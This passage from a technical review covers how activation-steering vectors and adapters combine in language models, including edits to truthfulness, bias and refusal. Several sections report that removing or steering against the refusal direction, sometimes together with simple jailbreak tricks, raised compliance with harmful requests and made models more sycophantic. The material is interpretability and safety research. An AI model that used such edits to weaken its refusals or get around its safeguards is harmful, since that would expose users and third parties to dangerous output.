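Vectors for opposite ends of a personality dimension, such as outgoing and solitary, had strongly negative cosines. Subtracting the solitary vector should therefore raise the readout for outgoingness, and Feng and colleagues found that subtracting it did increase extraversion beyond what the outgoing vector achieved alone. The nervous and careless vectors had a positive cosine, perhaps because the two traits often appear together in text.

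Some traits were hard to strengthen with any vector. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model already scored 93.5 for dependability, and adding the dependable vector at double strength changed this to 92.7. The self-interested vector at double strength raised its trait only from 7.7 to 20.8. A weak result for such a trait in a stack would be little evidence that the other vectors had interfered.

Weight changes can carry personality traits too. An adapter is a small set of trained weight changes, and you can combine two adapters by adding their changes, A and B, to the same weight matrix W:

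(W + A + B)x = Wx + Ax + Bx

For a given input x, the contributions to this matrix's output add up exactly, in either order. Unlike a steering vector, each contribution depends on the input. Adapters usually change many layers at once, so earlier changes also alter the inputs to later matrices.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an adapter that lowers conscientiousness and one that raises extraversion each change their own trait by nearly the same amount when combined as when used alone. Their combined effects on the other three Big Five traits are harder to predict. Some interactions are useful. An adapter that raises agreeableness makes the model comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, and adding a conscientiousness adapter prevents most of the extra refusals.

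Adapters from the same training process can also share side effects. Even a control adapter, trained to leave all five traits unchanged, makes the model more likely to apologise for correct answers when a user objects. If every adapter contains this shared part, adding five of them adds it five times. Large total strengths also tend to lower the 8B model's general knowledge scores.

Results for writing style are less encouraging. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built 36 style vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and combined up to four at once. They tested four methods of combining vectors, including one that applied each vector at a different layer. With every method, the traits became significantly weaker as the number of vectors grew. Stronger steering made the text less coherent, and the best balance between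 style strength and coherence depended on the setting.

Many of these styles were hard to steer even alone. Bullet points and a formal tone worked well in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least effective. Subbiah and colleagues also tuned the vectors on short questions but tested the combinations on summaries and emails, where many of the vectors were weaker even when used individually.

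### Why the results conflict

Steering vectors don't need separate layers to keep their effects, and separate layers don't guarantee that they will. Cao and colleagues and Feng and colleagues got both intended effects by adding vectors at one layer, while Subbiah and colleagues lost trait expression even with separate layers. When Kang and colleagues combined all three attributes, the conciseness and compliance vectors shared a layer, yet steering still beat prompting. There is little algebraic reason to expect separation to help by itself, because if the layers between two additions wrote nothing to the residual stream, the activations after the second would be the same as if both vectors had been added at the same layer. Separate layers do allow each vector to act where it works best, so it may need less strength.

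Strength probably explains part of the conflict. Subbiah and colleagues set each vector to the highest strength they found that kept the average coherence score at 75 out of 100 or above. Adding two vectors that are each near this limit could easily push coherence below 75, even if the vectors are perpendicular. Averaging them instead would preserve coherence but halve the strength of each. A fairer comparison would keep the total length of the shift fixed and retune the strengths for each combination.

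Overlap between the steering vectors could explain the reversed effect on opposition to immigration in the experiment by van der Weij and colleagues. Adding five vectors of length 1 changes the readout along any one of them by 1 plus the sum of its cosines with the other four. If those cosines average less than −0.25, adding the five vectors lowers the readout and subtracting them raises it. The vector for opposition to immigration may well have had a negative cosine with the one for agreeableness, but confirming this explanation would require its cosines with all four other vectors. Averaging and excessive strength don't explain the reversal, because averaging would only weaken the effect, and too much strength would make the model give the same answer every time, which brings the score towards 50%.

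Whether steering vectors keep their separate effects also depends on the behaviours they target. A model can give almost any answer in German, so language rarely conflicts with other attributes. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking often call for similar answers, but rhyme and a screenplay format place conflicting requirements on the same words. Such a conflict could remain even if the vectors were perpendicular and every later layer were linear.

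The studies also use different standards of success. Feng and colleagues mostly compare combined vectors with the unedited model, and Kang and colleagues compare them with prompting. Van der Weij and colleagues test whether each vector's effect is as strong in combination as it was alone. If two combined vectors each kept 70% of their effect, they would count as a success compared with the unedited model, but not compared with each vector alone.

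## Can truthfulness, bias and refusal be edited at the same time?

A full test of how edits for truthfulness, bias and refusal combine would run all eight on-off combinations: no edit, each edit alone, each pair, and all three together. The closest studies ran between two and five of these, and some edited toxicity instead of refusal. They also use the same names for different measurements. For example, a gain in "bias" can mean fewer stereotyped answers in one experiment and more refusals to state an opinion in another.

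### One vector per attribute, with gates

MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, edits truthfulness, toxicity and bias together at a single layer. Each attribute has its own steering vector θ and its own gate G, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token:

a′ = a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + G₃(a)θ₃

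G(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here, a is the output of the layer's attention step for one token, and training sets θ, w and b for each attribute. If w·a + b is 2, the gate is 0.88 and the token receives most of that attribute's vector. If it is −2, the gate is 0.12. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the bias gate should be high at "harmed" and close to zero at "the".

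All three gates depend on the same unedited activation, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. A final step rescales a′ to the original length of a. This limits the shift, but a large shift for one attribute then shrinks the contributions of the other two.

The training data are answers that show the desirable or the undesirable side of each attribute. The training loss has four terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
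|---|---|
| Alignment | Differences between the edited activations of undesirable answers and the activations of desirable ones |
| Preservation | Open gates on desirable answers (sum of G²) |
| Sparsity | Open gates on undesirable answers (sum of G) |
| Orthogonality | Overlap between steering vectors (sum of squared cosines over all pairs) |

The alignment term uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions, including their spread as well as their averages. It doesn't need a good and a bad answer to the same question. The sparsity term penalises every open gate on an undesirable answer, so a gate stays open only where its vector improves the alignment enough to outweigh the penalty.

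The alignment term for each attribute is computed after all three vectors are applied, so the loss would rise if, for example, the bias vector pushed the truthfulness examples away from their target. Training can therefore reduce interference even without the orthogonality term, which had a weight of 0.1 in these experiments, compared with 0.9 for each of the two gate penalties.

### Joint results and ablations

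The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model without chat training. Toxigen tests whether a model can avoid toxic statements about demographic groups. LITO is another steering method, and DPO fine-tunes a model on preferred answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| DPO | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
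| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

MAT-Steer improved all three scores and beat every other method. The same was true in Qwen2.5-7B, where the scores rose by 10.3, 8.1 and 5.9 points. Edits for truthfulness and bias can therefore both improve their targets in the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only two of the eight possible combinations, no edit and all three, so their results don't show how much the edits interfere. If the truthfulness vector alone would have brought the TruthfulQA score to 65, adding the other two vectors lowered it by three points, but if it would have reached only 58, adding them raised it.

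Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence with an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They report the ablation only for TruthfulQA.

| Version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| No edit | 49.9 |
| Alignment only | 53.8 |
| Alignment and orthogonality | 54.4 |
| Alignment and preservation | 55.5 |
| Alignment and sparsity | 56.7 |
| All four terms, without rescaling | 59.9 |
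| Full method | 61.9 |

Sparsity added 2.9 points to alignment, while orthogonality added 0.6, which may be noise on a test set of about 400 questions. Choosing when to apply each vector seems to have mattered more than the angles between them. But orthogonality could have helped more on Toxigen or BBQ, or with attributes that overlap more.

Another experiment compares the gates with simpler rules, such as steering every token or only the last one. MAT-Steer again scores highest, but its scores match those for Llama, while the unedited scores match those for Qwen. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from using different models.

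Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of attributes targeted in a writing task that had five, including helpfulness and coherence. MAT-Steer's margin over ordinary fine-tuning grew by 5.7 percentage points as the number of targeted attributes rose from one to four. This suggests that MAT-Steer handles additional attributes better than fine-tuning does, but the judge compared average scores across attributes, so one attribute could still have worsened.

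### A comparison with different baselines

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model. They could not fully reproduce the data split or adapt the MAT-Steer code, so they compared their results with the published ones.

| Study and method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
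|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen: no edit | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Nguyen: MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Ogasawara: no edit | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Ogasawara: adding, full strength | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Ogasawara: adding, tuned strength | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Ogasawara: setting | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Ogasawara: setting, orthogonalised | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

Adding the full difference of means lowered all three scores by 11.5 to 42 points. The drop could come from interference between the three vectors only if the model received them together. Ogasawara and colleagues write that they steered each trait "at +1", which could describe one joint edit or three separate ones.

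The orthogonalised method corrects for overlap between directions, so with a single direction it would be identical to plain setting. The scores in the last two rows differ, so the method must have used more than one direction. This is consistent with a joint edit, but the scores would also differ if the method corrected for all three directions and then changed only one readout at a time.

Adding the directions too strongly explains much of the damage in either case. The tuned version adds the same directions, but only at strengths in a range where the score rose fairly steadily on training data. Tuning brought Toxigen back from 47.0 to 81.0 and BBQ almost back to its starting point, even though the angles between the vectors stayed the same. TruthfulQA recovered only about half of its loss.

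The full-strength scores are also close to the 50% expected from guessing, since every question in this version of the tests has two possible answers. All of Ogasawara and colleagues' scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 questions per test. The standard error of a score near 50% would then be about 3.5 points, so 47.0 and 48.0 would be indistinguishable from chance. A model that has been edited too strongly and always picks the same letter would produce such scores.

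The two unedited models have very different scores, especially on Toxigen (48.1 and 89.0). Chat training alone can't explain this gap, because a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored only 50.0 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The test formats probably matter more. Ogasawara and colleagues discarded Toxigen texts with intermediate toxicity ratings and paired a clearly toxic text with a clearly benign one, which makes the choice easier. On TruthfulQA, they counted how often the model preferred a true answer to a false one. Nguyen and colleagues used MC2, the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers among all those listed.

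Because the baselines differ so much, which method looks better depends on how you measure improvement. On Toxigen, MAT-Steer gained 9.5 points and the orthogonalised setting gained 6.0, but MAT-Steer closed only 18% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 55% for the orthogonalised setting. Neither figure shows which method combines edits better. That would require testing both methods on the same model and questions, and scoring each edit alone.

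### A joint edit that includes refusal

An older experiment by Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, comes closer to the three targets. It edited Llama 2 13B Chat to do three things:

- correct false premises in questions, such as "the sun rises in the west"
- decline to choose between options such as capitalism and socialism
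- answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process?"

The first is a form of truthfulness. The second counts as bias in this study, although it concerns opinions instead of stereotypes. The third reduces false refusals.

Sparse activation control edits a few attention heads for each target. To find them, Xiao and colleagues ran the model on a prompt it tends to refuse and on a near-copy it answers, for example with "stop" in place of "kill". They then reran the first prompt, replacing one component's output with its output from the near-copy and holding everything else fixed. They edited the heads whose replacement changed the model's output most.

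For each chosen head, they recorded outputs under instructions that called for opposite behaviours, and fitted a bell curve to each group. The edit moves an output from its place in the unwanted group to the matching place in the wanted one. For a single number x, with averages μ₋ and μ₊ and standard deviations σ₋ and σ₊ for the unwanted and wanted groups, this is

x′ = μ₊ + (σ₊/σ₋)(x − μ₋)

The edit adds the difference of means if the two spreads are equal, and sets x to μ₊ if the wanted group has no spread. If the wanted group's spread is smaller than the other group's but not zero, the edit falls between adding and setting.

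Xiao and colleagues tested five of the eight combinations, all but the three pairs. The table compares their method with representation engineering (RepE), which steers whole layers along a principal component, the direction in which activations vary most.

| Edit | False premises corrected | Preference questions declined | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 10.8% | 67.0% |
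| Selected heads, one target at a time | 89.5% | 62.5% | 96.0% |
| Selected heads, all three targets | 86.1% | 53.8% | 88.5% |
| RepE, one target at a time | 90.4% | 39.2% | 95.0% |
| RepE, average of three directions | 72.6% | 5.0% | 61.0% |

With selected heads, the edits interfered with each other, but the joint edit kept 74% of the gain on both false premises and harmless requests, and 83% on preference questions. Averaging the RepE directions left every score below that of the unedited model. Dilution alone can't explain this result, because it would weaken the effects but not reverse them.

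Of the second and third edits, one makes the model decline more and the other makes it decline less. Both worked when applied together, which shows that the model can keep its responses to different kinds of prompt separate. These two targets also shared the most heads, 7 (14%), compared with 2 (4%) shared between false premises and the other two targets. When a head served several targets, Xiao and colleagues pooled the examples and gave the head one compromise edit.

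Much of the gain in truthfulness may not depend on which heads are edited. In a separate test, editing randomly chosen heads raised the share of false premises the model corrected from 76.6% to 84.7%, compared with 85.2% for the selected heads. Editing random heads had hardly any effect on the other two targets.

Editing all three targets together did little damage to refusals of harmful requests. The model's safety score on 500 harmful instructions fell from 99.4% to 98.3% after this joint edit, compared with 97.3% after an edit that targeted only false refusals. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 52.5% to 50.8% after the joint edit.

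Kang and colleagues' more recent combinations also change refusal, but they pair their compliance vector with language and conciseness, not with truthfulness or bias.

### Editing one behaviour and measuring the rest

Side effects of single edits can show which combinations are likely to cause problems. Siu and colleagues made edits to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, and measured behaviour on 18 datasets, which also cover social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, morality and political views. One of the datasets is TruthfulQA, but none of the edits targeted it. The hallucination edits targeted answers that contradict a given text or make unsupported claims.

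They tested five methods on three models and measured effectiveness as the share of the gap to a perfect score that an edit closes. The table divides effectiveness by entanglement, their measure of side effects. A ratio of 5 could mean that an edit closed half of the gap on its target and typically moved other scores by 10 percentage points. A negative ratio means that the target score got worse. Each cell lists the ratios for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in that order.

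| Method | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the difference of means at all layers | n/a, 6.7, 4.6 | −0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | 5.2, 5.6, 6.9 |
| Set the component at one layer | 6.0, 7.9, 9.7 | −1.0, 0.3, 1.2 | 2.0, 4.2, 2.2 |
| Add the difference of means at one layer | 0.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.4, 4.3, −0.1 |
| Add a principal component at one layer | −0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.8, 1.8, 0.6 | 1.8, 2.1, 5.3 |
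| Add principal components at several layers | −0.7, −0.3, 0.3 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 | 7.1, 1.4, 8.4 |

Refusal was the easiest to edit, at least for methods that remove or set a component. Bias edits had high ratios mainly because they changed little else. Even the successful ones closed less than 20% of the gap.

Removing refusal affected almost everything except GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. It made models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. It also made Llama much more likely to agree with toxic statements about demographic groups, but this effect was negligible in Qwen.

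Hallucination edits often had small side effects, but those aimed at contradictions greatly changed BBQ accuracy and political views in Gemma and Llama. In one setting where Siu and colleagues applied the edit only to prompts that resembled its intended targets, Llama still became more biased and answered harmful requests more often. Bias edits changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen.

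Across all the edits, scores for social behaviour, morality and political views changed most, by more than 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points. By default, the study discarded edits that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, refusal and hallucination edits were more effective, but side effects often more than doubled.

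Siu and colleagues did not try to strengthen refusal. They argue that adding the refusal vector makes models refuse everything, and that their models already answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests, which left little room for improvement.

The multiple-choice test in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for improvement. Adding a difference of means raised Gemma 7B's rate of choosing the target answer on refusal questions from 32% to 54%. But single edits can be unreliable. On hallucination questions, the same method raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate from 58% to 84%, while adding a principal component lowered it to 28%.

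### The evidence for each pair

**Truthfulness and bias** have the most direct evidence. MAT-Steer raised TruthfulQA and BBQ scores together. Ogasawara and colleagues also raised both scores by setting readouts, but it is unclear whether they applied those edits jointly. Both studies also edited toxicity, and neither reports results for each edit alone, so the amount of interference between truthfulness and bias is unknown. When Siu and colleagues made single edits, hallucination edits affected bias and bias edits affected hallucination, but the direction of these side effects varied between models.

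**Truthfulness and refusal** affect each other in the single-edit experiments. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction slightly lowered TruthfulQA scores. A hallucination edit also weakened refusal in Llama. Among these studies, only Xiao and colleagues tested both kinds of edit together. Their edits for false premises and false refusals each kept about three quarters of their effect when a third edit was also active. None of these studies strengthens refusal and truthfulness together. Such a test would also need to measure how informative the answers are.

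**Bias and refusal** are the pair with the least evidence. Removing refusal increased agreement with toxic statements in Llama but not in Qwen. Siu and colleagues measured refusal after bias edits, but they emphasise the side effect on hallucination. Xiao and colleagues changed both targets at once, but their bias edit works by making the model decline questions. None of these studies combines an edit to refusal with an edit against stereotypes as measured by BBQ.

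The effect of order is also untested for all three pairs. The theory of alternating projections makes its clearest predictions for two removals done one after the other, such as a refusal direction and then a bias direction, but none of these experiments tests such a sequence.

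## Does the angle between two edits predict whether they interfere?

In the linear theory, adding αu changes the readout along w by α(u·w), so the cosine between two edits should predict how much one will disturb the other. Kang and colleagues found preliminary support for this when they combined language and compliance vectors. Two larger studies from 2026 disagree about whether this prediction holds for behaviour in general. Both tested one steering vector at a time and measured its side effects, which become interference when a second edit targets the affected behaviour.

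### Side effects on refusal

Li and colleagues tested nine steering vectors on six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights, and none was explicitly about refusal. Each vector was a difference of means, computed from the same kind of prompt pairs that Panickssery and colleagues used.

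They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests. They sent the requests plainly and with two simple, well-known tricks, one aimed at how the reply begins and the other at its wording. With plain requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the tricks, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

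To test whether geometry explains these changes, they calculated one number for each vector:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) ÷ 3

They then fitted a straight line to the nine slopes in each model, using the vector's cosine with the refusal direction as the only predictor. The table shows how much of the variance in the slopes the cosine explained.

| Model | Plain requests | Pressure on the opening | Pressure on the wording |
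|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

In 17 of the 18 fits, vectors pointing towards the refusal direction lowered attack success, and those pointing away raised it. The exception is the 2% fit for Qwen 3B, where steering changed attack success by only 1.4 points on average, so there was almost no effect to explain. The Qwen models showed the same pattern on harmless requests, where vectors pointing away from refusal made false refusals rarer and those pointing towards it made them much more common.

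With only nine vectors per model, a correlation of −0.93 (87% of the variance) has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to −0.99. The fitted lines were much steeper in larger models. When the requests put pressure on the opening, a cosine higher by 0.1 went with a slope lower by 4 points in Llama 7B and 19 points in Qwen 32B. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. But they added the difference-of-means vectors without rescaling them, and a longer vector has a larger effect at the same cosine.

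To test whether the overlap causes the side effect, rather than just correlating with it, Li and colleagues removed the component along the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding it. The average change in attack success shrank by 11% in Qwen 3B and by 15–25% in the other models, so that component caused only part of the change. In Qwen 14B, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points when the requests put pressure on the opening.

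The two analyses use different statistics, which could account for some of this gap. For example, a vector that raises attack success by 10 points at both 1.5 and −1.5 has a slope of zero but an average change of 10 points. But reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect in these experiments, so most of the gap must come from something else. Vectors that overlap with the refusal direction may also overlap with other directions that influence refusal. The cosine would then be a good predictor even though the component it measures causes only part of the effect.

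*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* also found that overlapping families of steering directions can keep most of their effects when one of them is removed. Two geometrically separate families kept 92% of their effects on behaviour after each other's span was removed. The families for risk dispositions and Big Five profiles, which overlapped with others, kept 72% and 76% of their effects on the model's self-descriptions when one other family was removed at a time. But removing all the other families together largely eliminated the effect of the risk dispositions, so a set of edits can interfere strongly even when each pair interferes only mildly.

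### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied far more behaviours, from humour and empathy to cautious coding and refusal. They built a difference-of-means vector for each of 67 behaviours and kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They added each of these vectors at one fixed layer and five strengths, on 96 prompts ranging from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. A language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

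The results form a cross-effect matrix, with one row for each vector and one column for each behaviour:

Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of the slope of behaviour j's score against the strength of vector i

Multiplying an entry by the width of the strength range gives the total change in the score. Ong and colleagues limited that range for each vector so the text stayed coherent. The whole procedure used about 128,000 replies per model.

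| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that worked on their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Possible side effects that were significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Pairs with opposite effects in the two directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by the ordinary cosine | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |

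The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects are not just a result of disturbing the model.

Many side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. A stricter test of both effects confirmed all 39 such pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 that could be tested in Gemma 3 12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen. The cosine between two edits is the same in either order, so neither it nor any other symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly.

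The percentages for explained variance come from predictions about behaviours left out of the fit. Ong and colleagues also made the comparison in an earlier, smaller experiment on Gemma 3 4B, where they added each vector at its own best layer. The cosine explained none of the variance in that experiment, so it may not be informative for vectors that act at different layers.

They also found no support for using the cosine with the refusal direction as a safety check. The correlation between this cosine and the measured change in refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. Li and colleagues' results would imply a strong positive correlation, but the 95% confidence intervals exclude correlations above 0.19.

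About 64% of the variance in each matrix comes from one pattern, in which some vectors make the model show more initiative and give more examples and explanation, while others make it terse. Two edits with unrelated labels could therefore interfere because both change how much the model says. However, roughly half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when this pattern is removed.

### Steering a behaviour and detecting it

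Side effects can be asymmetric even in a completely linear model if the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers detect it. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) are the steering vectors for two behaviours, and later layers detect them along r₁ = (0.8, −0.6) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | Change in readout along r₁ | Change in readout along r₂ |
|---|---|---|
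| Add v₁ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Add v₂ | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Each vector strengthens its own behaviour, but the first vector also strengthens the second behaviour, while the second vector weakens the first behaviour. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, and so are the two detection directions, so neither cosine predicts either effect.

Ong and colleagues base their forecast on this distinction. They learn two things from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, without any steering:

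1. A matrix W, which predicts the activation a few layers later from the activation at the layer where they add the vectors.
2. A linear probe rⱼ at the later layer for each behaviour, which predicts the score for that behaviour.

The predicted effect of vector i on behaviour j is rⱼ·(Wvᵢ). This generally differs from the predicted effect of vector j on behaviour i.

Among the tenth of cases with the strongest forecasts, the forecast got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. The ordinary cosine was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own strongest tenth, and the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking side effects from most negative to most positive. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to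 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Both are far below the maximum of 0.79 to 0.91 possible given the reliability of the measurements.

Neither method predicts the size of a side effect well. The affected behaviour alone accounts for 34–49% of the variance in size, and the steered behaviour alone for only 5–15%. Some behaviours are easy to disturb, and a behaviour's average response to other vectors identifies the largest side effects better than the forecast does.

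### Personality vectors at right angles

If overlap caused most interference, making the vectors perpendicular should remove it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with vectors for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They compared the original vectors with five modified sets. One set comes from a symmetric method that makes all the vectors perpendicular at once:

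D′ = G^(−1/2)D

The rows of D are the original vectors, and G is their Gram matrix. Unlike Gram–Schmidt, this method doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. The new vectors stayed close to the originals and kept 83–94% of the original signal.

The table shows the results for Llama. Each number is the difference between steering up and steering down, on a scale from 1 to 5. The side effect is the largest change in any of the other four traits, regardless of sign.

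| Steered trait | Own effect, original | Side effect, original | Own effect, perpendicular | Side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The average side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9, although every pairwise cosine was now practically zero. Large side effects also remained in Ministral, where neuroticism was hard to steer with any set of vectors. Fluency also got worse in Llama. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down.

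Some of these side effects may come from the ratings. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/10, 1/9 or 1/8, and the denominator matches the number of questions about the steered trait in the standard 44-item questionnaire. So the judge, GPT-4o-mini, seems to have rated all five traits from answers to questions about only the steered one. An answer that sounds sociable may also sound agreeable and calm, whatever the angle between the edits. In the study by Ong and colleagues, the judge probably explains less of the side effects. The largest shared pattern in its scores for ordinary replies accounted for only 9–10% of the variance, compared with 64% in the cross-effect matrices.

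Gram–Schmidt did worst. In Llama, the vectors it produced for conscientiousness and extraversion lowered those traits instead of raising them. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors, but Gram–Schmidt cannot reverse a vector, because the part it keeps always has a positive cosine with the original. They used a QR decomposition, a numerical routine that often returns vectors with the opposite sign, so the reversal may be an artifact of that routine.

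Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, had already found that perpendicular refusal directions can affect each other. They proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected across the model's layers, including through nonlinear effects. Some pairs of refusal directions met this standard, so independent edits are possible, but measuring the angle at one layer is not enough to identify them.

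### What does a measured angle mean?

A cosine can also mislead because many different vectors may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a small steering vector v on the model's output scores by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then

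J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so adding v₀ makes no difference to the output, at least in this approximation. But it can make a large difference to the angles. Suppose the output ignores the third coordinate. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, while (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.5 and (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) have a cosine of −0.5. All three pairs have the same effects.

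The experiments are less convincing than the argument. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, and found that classifiers for traits such as formality and truthfulness gave nearly the same scores. But in a separate test with perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vectors, the next-token scores changed a lot. For formality in Qwen, the steering vector moved these scores by 43.7 units and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9. The perpendicular vectors clearly affected the model, and the classifiers may have missed the changes.

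For the same traits, difference-of-means vectors and principal-component vectors produced similar trait scores, even though the cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This would be strong evidence that vectors pointing in different directions can have similar effects if both changed the trait substantially, but the scores would also be similar if neither did.

Studies of refusal provide better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds several distinct directions that each control safety refusals about equally well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that steering along the different refusal directions it identifies has broadly similar effects. A third vector could therefore be perpendicular to one of two such directions but overlap with the other.

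The angle also depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. A general version of cosine similarity is

uᵀMw ÷ √(uᵀMu × wᵀMw)

where M is a matrix that gives some directions more weight than others. The ordinary cosine uses the identity matrix, while the cosine for LEACE edits uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the earlier LEACE example, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) had a cosine of −0.6 after whitening. Using the covariance matrix itself reverses the sign.

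| Matrix M | Directions with most weight | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | 0 |
| Inverse of the covariance | Those in which activations vary least | −0.6 |
| Covariance | Those in which activations vary most | 0.6 |

There are arguments for each choice. Using the inverse covariance makes the cosine less sensitive to correlations in the data. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates a similar matrix from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. It reports that using this matrix reduces the tendency of all activations to point the same way, and that the most similar pairs are still mostly related in meaning.

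The causal inner product, which Kiho Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is related but uses different data, the vectors that turn the final activation into scores for output tokens. It is computed from their covariance and, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, is designed to make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that these vectors are the same for every input, whereas activations change with the prompt. An angle measured in one of these spaces may be different in the other.

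*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage from a change Δ in the activation as ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from ordinary text (the covariance, if the activations average zero). This gives the most weight to directions in which activations are typically large, on the reasoning that many features use these directions, so moving along them disturbs more of the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy on each of six benchmarks was lower when this measure was higher, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This supports the measure as a guide to general performance, but not necessarily to interference with one particular edit.

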